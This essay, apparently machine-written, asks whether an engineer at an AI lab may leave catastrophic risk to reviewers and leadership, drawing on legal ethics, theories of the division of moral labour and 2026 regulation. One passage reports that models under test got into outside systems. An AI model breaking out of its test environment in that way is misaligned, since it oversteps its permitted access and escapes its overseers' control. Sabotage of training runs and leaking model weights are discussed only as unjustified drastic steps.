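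The rule on confidentiality leaves a moral decision to the lawyer. Under *ABA Model Rule 1.6*(b)(1), a lawyer "may reveal" a client's secrets to the extent she reasonably believes necessary to prevent death or serious injury, though some commentary describes this exception as requiring disclosure. The ABA explains that rules with "may" give lawyers discretion, and that no discipline should follow whichever way they use it. States can alter the wording. The Missouri Supreme Court's *Rule 4-1.6* (1994) keeps "may", while Illinois has changed it to "shall". Where the rule uses "may", a lawyer who stays silent and lets somebody die has broken no rule, but she can't claim that the rules required her silence.

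Lawyers also have considerable freedom to stop representing a client. Rule 1.16(b)(4) lets a lawyer withdraw when her client insists on action she considers repugnant or fundamentally disagrees with, even if withdrawing harms the client's interests. If the case is already before a court, she may need the judge's permission.

Rule 5.2 deals with junior lawyers, whose position is closest to Ruth's. A junior lawyer remains bound by the professional rules when she acts on someone else's orders, but she does not violate them if she follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. The rule does not protect her if the answer is unreasonable or the question isn't arguable.

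### The lawyer and the engineer compared

How much of the lawyer's position Ruth can borrow depends on which lawyer she has in mind.

| Feature | Criminal defence lawyer | Lawyer advising a company | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client with a right to the service | Yes, under the constitution | No | No |
| Opponent | The prosecutor | Often nobody | Nobody |
| Neutral judge | The court | Nobody, unless a dispute follows | Nobody; the company's leadership decides |
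| Enforceable professional rules | Yes, with discipline by courts or the bar | Yes, with the same discipline | No licence or disciplinary body |
| Freedom to decline | Wide before taking the case, narrower afterwards | Wide | Free to resign, less free to choose projects |

Ruth could treat the company's customers as her clients and adapt Pepper's argument. She might say that a model has many lawful uses, and that an engineer who withholds it imposes her own morals on people who want to use it. This argument has some force for colleagues who decide which requests an existing model should refuse, because refusing too much interferes with adults who are doing nothing illegal. It is much weaker as a defence of training a new model, because nobody loses a right when a more capable model does not exist, whereas a person who cannot find a lawyer may be unable to use rights she already has.

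Ruth lacks the opponent and judge who would make it safe for her to set her own judgement aside. Heffernan writes that if courts screened out unjustifiable claims perfectly, advocates would have little need to refuse any. They sometimes have to refuse because the screening sometimes fails. How far Ruth can set her judgement aside likewise depends on how well other people check what she builds. The leadership has a stake in the answer, which a court is not supposed to have, and nobody is assigned to argue the public's side to it.

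Professional rules limit partisanship in ways an employer can't waive. A lawyer whose client asks her to present false evidence must refuse, and may lose her licence if she doesn't. Engineers have codes of ethics too, but a machine-learning engineer needs no licence to practise, so she can't lose one for breaking them. The only enforceable limits on her work are her employer's policies and the general law.

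Lawyers and engineers can usually decline work, which weakens their claim to be free from blame. English barristers have a better excuse, because their "cab-rank" rule requires them to accept clients in order, as taxi drivers in a queue accept passengers. Wendel says that barristers are widely thought to evade the rule, but its purpose is to stop observers from judging a barrister by her clients. American lawyers have no such rule. Even the right to counsel in criminal cases doesn't oblige any particular lawyer to take a case. Ruth applied for her job and can quit, though she may have less say over her next project than a law firm partner has over the next case.

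Her continuing service also makes her position harder to defend. Gordon distinguishes defending the mobster John Gotti against a murder charge, which concerns a past act, from regularly advising the Gotti family, which helps make future acts possible. A lab's staff also provide continuing help with future acts, though their work is not otherwise comparable to serving organised crime.

Ruth's most promising argument from legal ethics is Wendel's appeal to law as a settlement. Training a large model is legal, and she could say that if society wanted it stopped, society would stop it. The argument works best where legislators have considered the danger and decided what to allow. If they haven't yet dealt with it, the lack of a prohibition shows only that the question is open.

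The reasoning behind Rule 5.2 also applies in part to engineers. If an engineer doubts that a planned safety test is thorough enough, and her manager, who knows the subject, gives a reasonable answer on which experts differ, it is probably permissible for her to go along with it. Her job does then change what she may do, though modestly, and the same reasoning covers many disagreements at work. It would not cover an instruction to carry on after the company has dropped the test to meet a release date.

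### Moral activism at a lab

If Ruth adopted Luban's view, she would first have to find out what the company plans to do with the model, since she could no longer treat this as someone else's business. She would then take her objections to people who can act on them and try to change their minds. The Cravath memo is a good example to follow. Its twelve signers told the partners, who had the authority to decide, what they objected to and why. The memo also fits Simon's advice to talk hard choices over with others.

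She might also attach conditions to her work. Heffernan recommends that advocates offer "qualified access", in which a lawyer takes the case if the client gives up some objectionable advantage. Ruth could agree to a training run provided the company completes certain tests before using the model on its own systems, and say in advance that she will stop if it doesn't. If setting conditions failed, she could decline the project or resign. Disclosing the danger to outsiders would come last and need the strongest reasons, because her colleagues and her employer have relied on her discretion.

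Luban has some evidence that speaking up can change what other people do. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks, and 63 percent complied. Compliance rose to 90 percent when Milgram paired volunteers with a partner who obeyed without complaint, and fell to 10 percent when the partner refused. The effect may be smaller among colleagues with careers and shares in the company than among volunteers who have just met. Still, an engineer's objection may matter more than the loss of her labour would.

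Spaulding's point about knowledge is probably the best argument against activism at a lab. Ruth may know the training data very well but know little about the release plans, the company's security, or how close its rivals are. She can ask, but if engineers often refuse work because of what they learn, leadership has a reason to tell them less. An engineer who knows only her own part of the system is less likely to notice that something is wrong with the whole.

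The objection from moral disagreement needs restating, because people at a lab disagree mainly about how likely mass death is and whether stopping would make it less likely, rather than about whether it would be bad. Luban compares a conscientious lawyer to a juror who finds narrowly for the plaintiff and must then award full damages despite remaining doubts. That comparison doesn't suit Ruth. She doesn't have to decide whether disaster is more likely than not before she acts, because a 1 in 20 chance might be reason enough to refuse. Even after she has made up her mind, she should keep weighing her doubts instead of treating that chance as a certainty.

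Some activist measures are also much riskier than others when many people can take them. Suppose a lab has 500 engineers, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a drastic step is justified. If the step is to refuse a project, the lab loses about five people's help, and the others can carry on. If the step is to sabotage a training run or publish the model's files, one mistaken engineer can do the damage alone, and the chance that at least one is mistaken exceeds 99 percent. So objecting, refusing and leaving are the easiest forms of activism to defend.

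Wendel argued in 2006 that lawyers need some moral discretion as a safety valve, because a role that allowed none would attract only morally insensitive people. If engineers can act on a scruple only by resigning, a lab may similarly lose its most worried engineers first and leave their work to those who remain. An activist who argues and sets conditions before she resigns can slow this process, but only if the company is willing to keep employees who do so.

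## When responsibility can be divided between builders and decision-makers

A defence lawyer can leave the case against her client to the prosecutor, because making that case is the prosecutor's job and judging it is the court's. This is a moral division of labour, and Ruth's claim depends on her company having one. She sets aside what her model may do to people, assuming that somebody else is dealing with it.

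Everyday work depends on dividing responsibility in this way. A nurse who gives an injection, for example, relies on a clinical trial without rerunning it. Williams (2006), in "Infrastructures of Responsibility", counts such reliance among the moral achievements of modern institutions. People who can count on others need to plan for far fewer contingencies and have less reason to interfere in each other's work. Agreement about who decides also has some value even when the decisions are imperfect, because people who share an aim can still defeat it by quarrelling about the means. Williams thinks individual moral reflection is fragile, and that "getting it right" asks too much of most of us. But he concedes that institutions often keep their members from seeing responsibilities that nobody is meeting.

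Applbaum points out that defenders of divided roles make claims of very different strengths. The strongest is that things go better when everyone attends to something narrow than when everyone tries to consider everything. A conditional claim, common in defences of soldiers and lawyers, is that once some people are partisan, it is best for everyone to be, though it might be better still if no one were. The most modest is that the institution adequately neutralises the bad effects of partisan conduct. Ruth could rely on this last claim, since her indifference would do little damage if others at the company reliably made up for it.

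### Institutions and persons

One version divides responsibility between a society's institutions and its members. Halliday (2013), in *Justice, Institutions, and Luck*, considers its best-known expression to be probably John Rawls's warning against confusing the standards that make institutions just with those that govern a person's own conduct. Cheng (2020), a doctoral thesis on Rawls and his critics, sets out Rawls's reasons. A society's major institutions shape people's prospects and characters, and bargains that are fair one at a time can add up to something unfair. Suppose the farmers in a valley sell land freely at honest prices, and after a century three families own all of it. No single buyer did wrong or could have prevented this, so taxes and inheritance law have to correct it. Once they do, people may pursue their own aims, "secure in the knowledge" that the necessary rules are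 in force elsewhere.

Thomas Nagel thinks everyone occupies two standpoints. From the personal standpoint, our own projects and attachments matter most, and from the impersonal one, everybody matters equally. In *Equality and Partiality*, a review of Nagel's 1991 book of the same name, Cohen (1993) explains that Nagel wants institutions to meet the impersonal demands so that individuals have room for their own lives. But institutions survive only while people support them, and Nagel feared that democratic politics under capitalism encourages people to use public institutions for private ends. A lab's safety review is similarly vulnerable because it lasts only as long as people who want to release models keep supporting it.

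The philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the reviewer) objected that Rawls demands too little of individuals. Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible. A talented surgeon might work fewer hours when her taxes rise, even though she would still be much richer than most people. Lower taxes on surgeons may then help the poor, but only because surgeons like her are unwilling to work as hard without them. Cohen thought it absurd to make institutions solely responsible for equality and exempt her from any responsibility. He wanted an "egalitarian ethos" to guide personal choices too.

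Samuel Scheffler answered him in 2005, in a symposium with Munoz-Dardé. He describes the division of moral labour as a strategy for accommodating diverse values, and denies that it is "an apology for economic self-interest". He thinks that friendship and loyalty matter, as do justice and equality, and that neither pair is just a means to the other. Institutions can be responsible for justice while individuals honour the values of personal life. According to Porter (2011), in *Equality and Tradition*, a review of Scheffler's later essays, Scheffler thinks institutions are needed because, in a complex modern society, no feasible rules of personal conduct could by themselves guarantee that the whole system is fair.

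Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, had already rejected dualism, the idea that institutions and persons need separate basic principles. Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, counts Murphy and G. A. Cohen as its "monist" critics. For Murphy, leaving justice to institutions is a practical device that lightens the burden on each person, but everyone still shares the goal. If the institutions are failing, he holds, a person may achieve more by acting directly than by pressing for reform, and in that case she should act directly.

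Cheng agrees with the monists that Scheffler separates the two sets of values too sharply. For example, someone who pays her taxes and then gives part of what is left to the poor seems to make her society more just. Cheng still defends Rawls, but on the ground that free citizens may pursue their own aims within just institutions without having to justify them to everyone else.

Neither side helps Ruth much. The freedom Scheffler defends is mainly the freedom to pursue one's own plans when one could do more good by helping strangers. Ruth wants the freedom to help create a danger to strangers, which personal morality restricts much more tightly. Both sides also expect individuals to do something when institutions are missing or broken. Murphy would have them act directly, and Rawls held that they have a natural duty to help create just institutions where none exist.

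### Roles in public institutions

Work can also be divided among the people inside an institution. In his 1970s essay *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, Nagel asks why officials seem morally insulated from what they do in office. Elliot Richardson was the American secretary of defense during a bombing campaign in Cambodia that Nagel considers completely illegal. He later won wide praise for resigning as attorney general when Nixon wanted him to dismiss Archibald Cox. Nagel calls Richardson's sense of honour "highly selective".

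He suspects that officials accept strict limits on using their position to enrich themselves, and that in exchange people judge them leniently for what they do with public power. An engineer who gives away most of her salary might receive the same leniency, although her donations don't make her model any safer.

Nagel thinks roles change what people should do. An office can reserve some of a person's time and power for a special purpose, and so limit the claims of other purposes. But like Applbaum, he thinks a contract to kill creates no obligation, and he adds that a parent can't even commit herself to serving her children in complete disregard of everyone else. The added power that comes with a job should perhaps be used mainly for the institution's benefit, but Nagel denies that prohibitions on harming outsiders weaken correspondingly.

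Nagel also argues that because public institutions serve large numbers of people and divide labour "both in execution and in decision", results and impartiality matter more in judging them than in judging private conduct. A well-designed institution may therefore include roles whose holders follow principles that would be wrong for a private person. For example, a tax inspector may take money that a neighbour may not. How much ruthlessness is acceptable depends on the moral features of the institution, so holding an office isn't enough to justify what an official does. Nagel is mainly concerned with states, but he extends the point "in some degree" to bodies such as universities and political parties.

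### Profit and efficiency

Milton Friedman held that managers should increase profits within the law and ethical custom. This rule implies a simple division of labour, in which other people, chiefly in government, look after social aims. The rule alone doesn't settle what a manager should do when a gap in the law allows a harmful but profitable strategy.

Joseph Heath's market failures approach derives the rules of business from efficiency instead of from rights or fairness, according to *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, a review of Heath's 2014 book. Firms that compete for customers push prices down and put resources to better use. Under ideal conditions the result is Pareto efficient, which means nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Because efficiency justifies hard competition, it also sets limits on how firms may compete. Russell gives the example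 of a manager who may cut prices even if this ruins family-run shops, but may not agree with a rival to keep prices high. She also may not profit from other market failures, for instance by dumping waste and leaving the neighbours to bear the cost.

Heath's view would permit some harsh conduct at a lab, such as Ruth's company undercutting a translation agency and putting it out of business. But if criminals use her model to attack a hospital, the harm falls on people who took no part in the sale, and harm of this kind is a standard example of market failure. So Heath's view, the most developed defence of business roles, still requires her company to consider the danger she wants to set aside.

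Critics think Heath permits too much. On his view, a manager may offer the lowest wages she can get away with, which many people find unconscionable. Russell sympathises, and suggests arguing that a manager's role excludes some considerations but not fairness to employees. Endörfer and Larue object that Heath's approach fails to rule out significant harms even in perfectly competitive markets. They argue that in real markets it demands too much if the aim is still efficiency and too little if it isn't. They also doubt that Heath's remedies would work.

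Steinberg (2017) goes further, as the title *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* indicates. One reason for worry is what economists call the theory of the second best. When one of the conditions for efficiency fails, satisfying the others may not make the market more efficient. For example, a factory that stops polluting may lose its customers to a dirtier one. Russell also cites Abraham Singer, who argues that business people must attend to some failures of justice too, particularly where the welfare state neglects its own responsibilities. On Singer's view, then, managers can normally leave some tasks to the state but must take them on when the state doesn't do them.

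### Applbaum's two challenges

One of Applbaum's two challenges to defenders of a division of moral labour is factual. They must specify the mechanism by which narrow attention produces good results, and show that the conditions it needs hold. He asks how misleading advertisements are supposed to lead to efficient markets or legitimate government. Heath at least offers a mechanism, and much of the criticism of him concerns whether its conditions hold. Somebody defending Ruth would have to explain how a person who can stop the release would learn of a danger that she notices and ignores.

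Applbaum's other challenge, a conceptual one, is that even if a system works well, it doesn't follow that each member should reason narrowly. It may be good for a society to contain many conflicting beliefs, but that gives nobody a reason to adopt or spread a false one. Similarly, a lab might benefit from having some engineers who never think about release, but that wouldn't give Ruth, who does think about it, a reason to stop.

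The conceptual challenge can be answered in cases where considering more would spoil the result. A second examiner should not look at the first examiner's mark before grading a script, because the two marks are meant to be independent. Linda Keen's refusal to weigh the isotope shortage at Chalk River similarly protected nuclear safety from competing concerns. It is much harder to see what Ruth would spoil by thinking about deployment. She might do damage by acting on her conclusions alone and in secret, but if she tells the reviewers what worries her, they will usually decide better. A good division of labour may therefore require her to accept a decision she disagrees with, but it gives her no reason to stop noticing problems.

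### Four conditions for handing a question over

In *Responsibility Magnets and Shelters in Institutional Action*, Ludwig (2025) explains how responsibility can be handed over within an organisation. He distinguishes the roles of making decisions, overseeing others, establishing facts and carrying out instructions. Someone who accepts authority to decide assures her colleagues that she will respect moral limits, so they no longer have to investigate every decision themselves. In one of his examples, the head of an oil company orders drilling beside sensitive wetlands without assessing the risk of a spill. If oil then spills, she bears the blame, and the staff who carried out her order are presumptively blameless. Ludwig calls positions like hers "responsibility magnets" and positions like theirs "responsibility shelters".

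The shelter covers a person who carries out instructions only if she is entitled to rely on whoever gives them and has no information available that makes a risk of harm reasonably salient. Ruth's worry suggests that she may already have such information. Ludwig also restricts his account to organisations that people can reasonably take to be responsive to moral principles. He thinks that anyone who knowingly joins an organisation whose leaders are insensitive to those principles is to blame for taking a moral risk.

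He is writing about blame for harm that has already happened, whereas Ruth wants a permission before she starts. But the first step is the same for both. She needs somebody else to have taken over the job of finding out whether the model is too dangerous to use, and of acting on the answer. For the danger to get its due weight after she sets it aside, four things must be true of that person:

1. She actually has the question.
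2. She has the information she needs to answer it.
3. She has the power to say no.
4. She is not under the same pressure to say yes.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Ruth may leave the judgement about release to the evaluation team. The evaluators may believe that their job is only to measure what the model can do, and leave the judgement to the leadership. The leadership may assume that the evaluators would have objected if anything were seriously wrong. Nobody then makes the judgement, because each has left it to someone else.

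The person with the authority may know less than the people below her. Ludwig imagines a spokesperson, Drew, whose employer, Caden, gives her a statement to read out. Caden knows that the statement is false and likely to cause political violence, but Drew has no way of telling, so Caden, not Drew, is responsible for the result. Drew would be the responsible one if she knew of the danger and Caden could not have known. Ruth knows what went into the training data and how the run behaved, perhaps in more detail than anyone who approves releases.

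A reviewer who can write a critical memo but can't delay a launch fails the third condition. She may still be useful, because her memo may persuade someone who can delay it. In that case Ruth is relying on that person, and should ask whether he meets the conditions.

The fourth condition explains why handing the question to somebody more senior isn't enough. If Ruth is tempted to overlook a problem because the company needs a release this quarter, a manager whose bonus depends on that release will probably be tempted too. Ludwig holds that oversight must be separate from the work it covers, because it requires independent assessment. The reviewer can be under pressure too, as long as it doesn't favour the same result, just as a prosecutor and a defence lawyer both want to win but want opposite verdicts.

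Ruth can't audit her whole company, and these conditions are matters of degree, so reasonable assurance that they are met has to be enough. How much assurance is reasonable depends on what could go wrong. If she is writing an error message, a colleague's word is enough. If the model might help somebody make a biological weapon, she should want to know who decides, what information they see, and when they last said no. How well AI companies meet the conditions depends on their actual procedures. Even a company that met all four would still need the legitimacy to ask its staff to rely on it.

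### What the builder keeps

A builder who hands over the decision still has a duty to pass on what she knows, because the second condition often depends on her. Suppose a company plans 100 releases, of which 10 should be stopped. Its reviewers catch six of those 10 when builders report their concerns, but only three when builders say nothing.

| | Bad releases caught | Bad releases stopped | Bad releases that go ahead |
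|---|---|---|---|
| Builders report concerns | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Builders say nothing | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Builders report, but the leadership overrules half the objections | 6 | 3 | 7 |

When builders stay silent, 3 more bad releases go ahead. The reviewers make the decision even if a builder says nothing, but they make it less well without her report, so calling releases their responsibility doesn't settle the question. If she works on one of the 10 bad releases, and her report would help as much as reports usually do, her silence raises the chance that it goes ahead from 40 to 70 percent.

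She usually won't know whether her release is one of the 10. For a release picked at random, keeping quiet raises the chance that it is bad and goes ahead from 4 to 7 percent. The increase is larger if she has a specific worry. If half the releases that worry her in this way are bad, keeping quiet about one raises that chance by 15 percentage points (0.5 × 0.3). That is a lot of risk to impose on other people when she could raise the worry in an email.

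She also cannot defend her work by citing the reviewers' 60 percent catch rate. They achieve that rate only when builders report, and she is not reporting. When builders stay silent, the process she relies on catches only 30 percent of bad releases.

Reporting may also lead the reviewers to delay some of the 90 good releases by mistake, perhaps 6 for every 3 extra bad ones they stop. Those delays aren't worthwhile if the bad releases would only have annoyed customers, but they are well worth it if the bad releases would have helped criminals shut down hospitals. The stakes also determine whether reporting is enough. Even when every builder speaks up, 4 bad releases still go ahead. If each of those could kill thousands of people, Ruth can't reasonably say that the reviewers have the danger under control, however conscientiously she reports.

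In the table's last row, the builders and reviewers both do their jobs, but 7 bad releases still go ahead, as many as if the builders had kept quiet. The arrangement fails the third condition because the reviewers can't enforce their objections, and more reports of the same kind won't fix that. Ludwig thinks that people who learn that others are misusing their authority must stop contributing to the harm and use whatever authority they have to end it. For Ruth this might mean asking the leadership why it overrules the reviewers, or pressing for a rule that it must give reasons when it does. If that fails, she can no longer cite the reviewers as a reason to carry on, and she should stop working on the releases in question. This doesn't give her the authority to decide releases herself.

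Objecting does not always fulfill this duty. Ludwig compares a committee vote to two groups pushing a boulder at the top of a cliff, one trying to send it down onto a house and the other trying to hold it back. Members who vote against a harmful decision are like the people holding the boulder back, and we often don't blame them for the result. An engineer who objects to a model's release but keeps training it is pushing in both directions. Whether her objection makes up for her work depends partly on how likely the objection is to change what the company does.

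## Whether AI companies are legitimate enough to grant permissions to their staff

Suppose the reviewers at Ruth's company know everything she knows, can stop a release, and gain nothing from allowing one. Ruth would still be relying on an arrangement her employer made, and many of the people her model might harm have never dealt with her employer. For the arrangement to permit her to set their safety aside, the company needs some standing to decide how much danger they face.

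Being well organised doesn't give a company that standing, just as it doesn't permit a gang's driver to take part in a bank robbery. The gang could appoint a careful safety officer with a veto, but it would still have no authority over bystanders' lives to pass on to its members. Russell allows that an illegitimate role may still give its holder some extra reasons, which he must weigh against all the others. The driver may have a reason to help because the gang is counting on him, but that reason weighs little against a bystander's life.

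### Legitimacy, justification and acceptance

Institutions can be more or less justified, since one may be fairer or more useful than another, but Russell treats legitimacy as a threshold that an institution either meets or doesn't. He compares the obligation that a legitimate role places on its holder to the duty to obey the laws of a legitimate state, though he admits that this duty is itself contestable.

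In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes a state's justification from its legitimacy. Justifying a state means showing that having it is better than doing without it. Its legitimacy is its right to rule particular people, which Simmons thinks depends on its dealings with them, above all on whether they consented. Similarly, a window cleaner who cleans a stranger's windows unasked has no right to bill her, even if he is the best in the city.

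Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers a justification for his company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it, and that a careful company can push its competitors to copy it by publishing its safety methods and attracting staff who want to work responsibly. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but thinks Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. If he is right, the world is better off with Anthropic in it, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic may decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

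Public acceptance is a separate question. Sociologists, following Max Weber, often call a regime legitimate when people believe it is entitled to rule, but people can believe this of a tyrant or deny it of a fair court. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, reported that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. These figures can't show that AI companies are illegitimate, but they make it hard to argue that the public has tacitly agreed to the current pace by using the products. The poll also covers only Americans, who are about 4 percent of the people a global disaster would affect.

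### How high the bar is

Russell sets a low bar for legitimacy, since he assumes that Naylor's lawful lobbying for tobacco meets it even if lobbyists exploit unfair advantages. A frontier lab easily meets that standard. A low bar has some merit, because most people work for flawed institutions, and a standard that almost every employer failed would leave nurses and bus drivers without any role-based permissions. But Russell adopts the assumption to make the lobbyist's case difficult, and doesn't argue that a lawful business has standing to take any risk the law has not yet forbidden.

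Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate for someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by relying on her own judgment. He adds that deciding correctly must matter at least as much as deciding for herself. Suppose the company's biologists give Ruth a list of virology papers to keep out of the training data. She has a reason not to help poisoners but no training in virology, so she acts on that reason better by following the list than by judging the papers herself.

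This is a promising route for Ruth. Her own reasons include her duties to strangers, so if she fulfils those duties better by deferring to the leadership, the strangers can hardly complain that she deferred. Whether deferring helps her fulfil them depends on which mistakes the leadership makes as well as how many. Suppose 2 of 10 proposed training runs are too dangerous. Ruth would refuse both, along with 3 safe ones. The leadership would refuse one dangerous run and approve everything else, so it would be right 9 times out of 10 and Ruth only 7. But if approving a dangerous run does 100 units of harm and refusing a safe one does 5, Ruth's mistakes would do 15 units of harm and the leadership's would do 100. Deferring would then make her worse at doing what she has most reason to do.

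Raz's authority can also be piecemeal. The biologists' list may bind Ruth while the decision to start the run does not.

Other philosophers set stricter conditions for legitimacy. Simmons thinks hardly any existing state has the consent it needs to be legitimate towards most of its citizens, and a company has even less consent from people who have never signed anything with it. Applbaum argues in *Legitimacy* (2019) that a government rules legitimately only if it secures basic rights, gives citizens an equal say in who governs, and acts coherently, so that its actions reflect its decisions and its decisions reflect its reasons. Chiara Cordelli argues in *The Privatized State* (2020) that private organisations given public functions by governments make decisions about people's rights and duties that they have no standing to make, however competent or well-meaning they are.

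Applbaum and Cordelli are writing about public power, and private businesses don't need democratic approval for ordinary decisions such as changing their opening hours. Their standards apply to a lab only if it does something like governing. Deciding how high a risk of disaster a whole population must live with seems to qualify.

### Selling a product and risking a catastrophe

One argument for the labs' legitimacy is that they are ordinary companies in most respects. They operate lawfully in a market democracy, customers choose their products, staff choose to work there, and injured people can sue. Outsiders haven't consented to the risks, but a rule against endangering others without everyone's consent would also forbid driving to work or flying a plane over a town.

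Driving is acceptable partly because public rules limit how dangerous it may be and drivers must carry insurance to pay the people they injure. Neither condition is easy to meet for a catastrophe. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million or more when they decide which safety rules are worth their cost. At that rate, a disaster that killed 300,000 people would do $3 trillion of damage, well above Anthropic's stock market value of roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. The company couldn't pay that, and if the disaster were bad enough there would be nobody left to compensate. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Investors who read that could decline to buy the shares, but everyone else bears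 the same risk without being offered a choice.

The people at risk often have no direct dealings with the lab. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain that runs from the developer, through firms that adapt the model, to the user, and finally to a recipient who is affected by what the AI does but had no part in producing it. Regulating the user, such as a bank or a hospital, may not protect the recipient, because the user may not know about a danger that arose earlier in the chain. Sometimes a supplier has kept it confidential. Reed and colleagues argue that regulators have assumed that the people they hold responsible can both foresee a risk and control it.

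Public bodies had set a limit on the risk a reactor operator could take before Linda Keen had to apply it at Chalk River. By her figures, international standards allow about a one-in-a-million chance of a major reactor failure. No public body has set a comparable limit for AI, though Evan Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above one in ten. The two figures measure different things, and many people think Hubinger's is far too high.

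A company might well be legitimate as a seller of products but lack the standing to take catastrophic risks. An airline, for example, may set its own fares, and an analyst there can disregard the disappointment of families who can't afford to fly. But the airline may not decide for itself how often engines can fail, and a mechanic who finds a cracked turbine blade can't disregard it on the grounds that the timetable is someone else's job.

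The company can settle some questions about an AI model and not others, even though the same training run produces both the product and the danger. The airline's planes are also both a product and a danger. Ruth's employer can tell her to disregard what the model will do to a rival translation agency, and her role may exclude that consideration. If the company has no standing on the question of catastrophe, her role doesn't exclude that risk, and she has to weigh it as the balancing model requires. She might still conclude that she should build the AI model, perhaps for Amodei's reasons, but she would then have to think those reasons good. That is a much larger commitment than saying that deployment is somebody else's job.

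### Laws and promises in force

AI companies would have a stronger claim to legitimacy if a public authority had set limits on the danger they may create and the companies stayed within those limits. Four measures come closest to setting such limits.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement by the European Commission since August 2026 | Documentation for all; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the most capable models | The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
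| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | None; fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |

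The European rules are the strongest, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Under these rules, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when Ruth does most of her work.

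California's law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul drops that ban and follows California's approach.

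None of the four requires a company to get permission before a training run, whereas the operator of a new reactor must get permission before switching it on. A company that obeys all four has met its duties to test and disclose. This helps outsiders considerably, since they can at least find out more about the danger, but nobody acting for them has agreed to that danger.

The White House Accord is the most recent and the loosest. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It followed several incidents in which models under test got into outside systems. Under its terms, the companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and hacking, and their boards should make sure the problems auditors find get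 fixed.

The deadlines were not set until December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promise only that they "will aim to" hold a meeting of their board committees by that day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

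A defender of the labs could reply that this looseness is a public decision. Trump called the Accord morally binding and, Mascellino reports, said that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that his vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. An elected government knew of the danger and chose self-regulation, so the companies aren't exploiting a gap that lawmakers overlooked.

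This argument is better than one based on the absence of a law, and it carries some weight for Americans. But the Accord is an agreement between a president and six companies, and Congress never voted on it. Canada's House of Commons did vote on the particular risk at Chalk River. The US government also can't consent on behalf of people in Lagos or Jakarta. Cordelli's objection seems strongest here, because a government that leaves companies to police themselves on dangers to other people has left a public function to private companies.

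### When the leaders ask for limits

The people who run the labs don't all claim the standing that Ruth's defence gives them. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises him as warning that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web).

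Amodei wants a statute to bind the labs, while Altman and Brockman start from an agreement among the labs themselves. Such an agreement might reduce the danger just as much, but it would give the people at risk no more say than they had before.

People often want a rule that they wouldn't follow alone, so a chief executive can call for outsiders to have the power to stop a risky training run without conceding that his own company's decision isn't enough. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that hockey players went without helmets because a helmet put them at a slight disadvantage, though many of them would have voted to make helmets compulsory. A lab's leader can similarly believe that everyone should slow down and that his company would achieve nothing by slowing down first. Amodei says roughly this about pausing, which he calls infeasible as well as undesirable, though he adds that Anthropic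 would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

But the hockey players were risking their own heads, whereas much of the risk from a race between labs falls on people outside them. Those people have a complaint whether or not each lab is acting sensibly given what the others do.

Anthropic has also done some of what it asks for before any law requires it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology industry, reports that the company already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. Amodei suggested that legislation require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Anthropic may have settled on the shorter wait because a longer one would put it too far behind rivals that don't wait at all. In that case, an engineer can't infer from the 14-day limit that two weeks is long enough to be safe.

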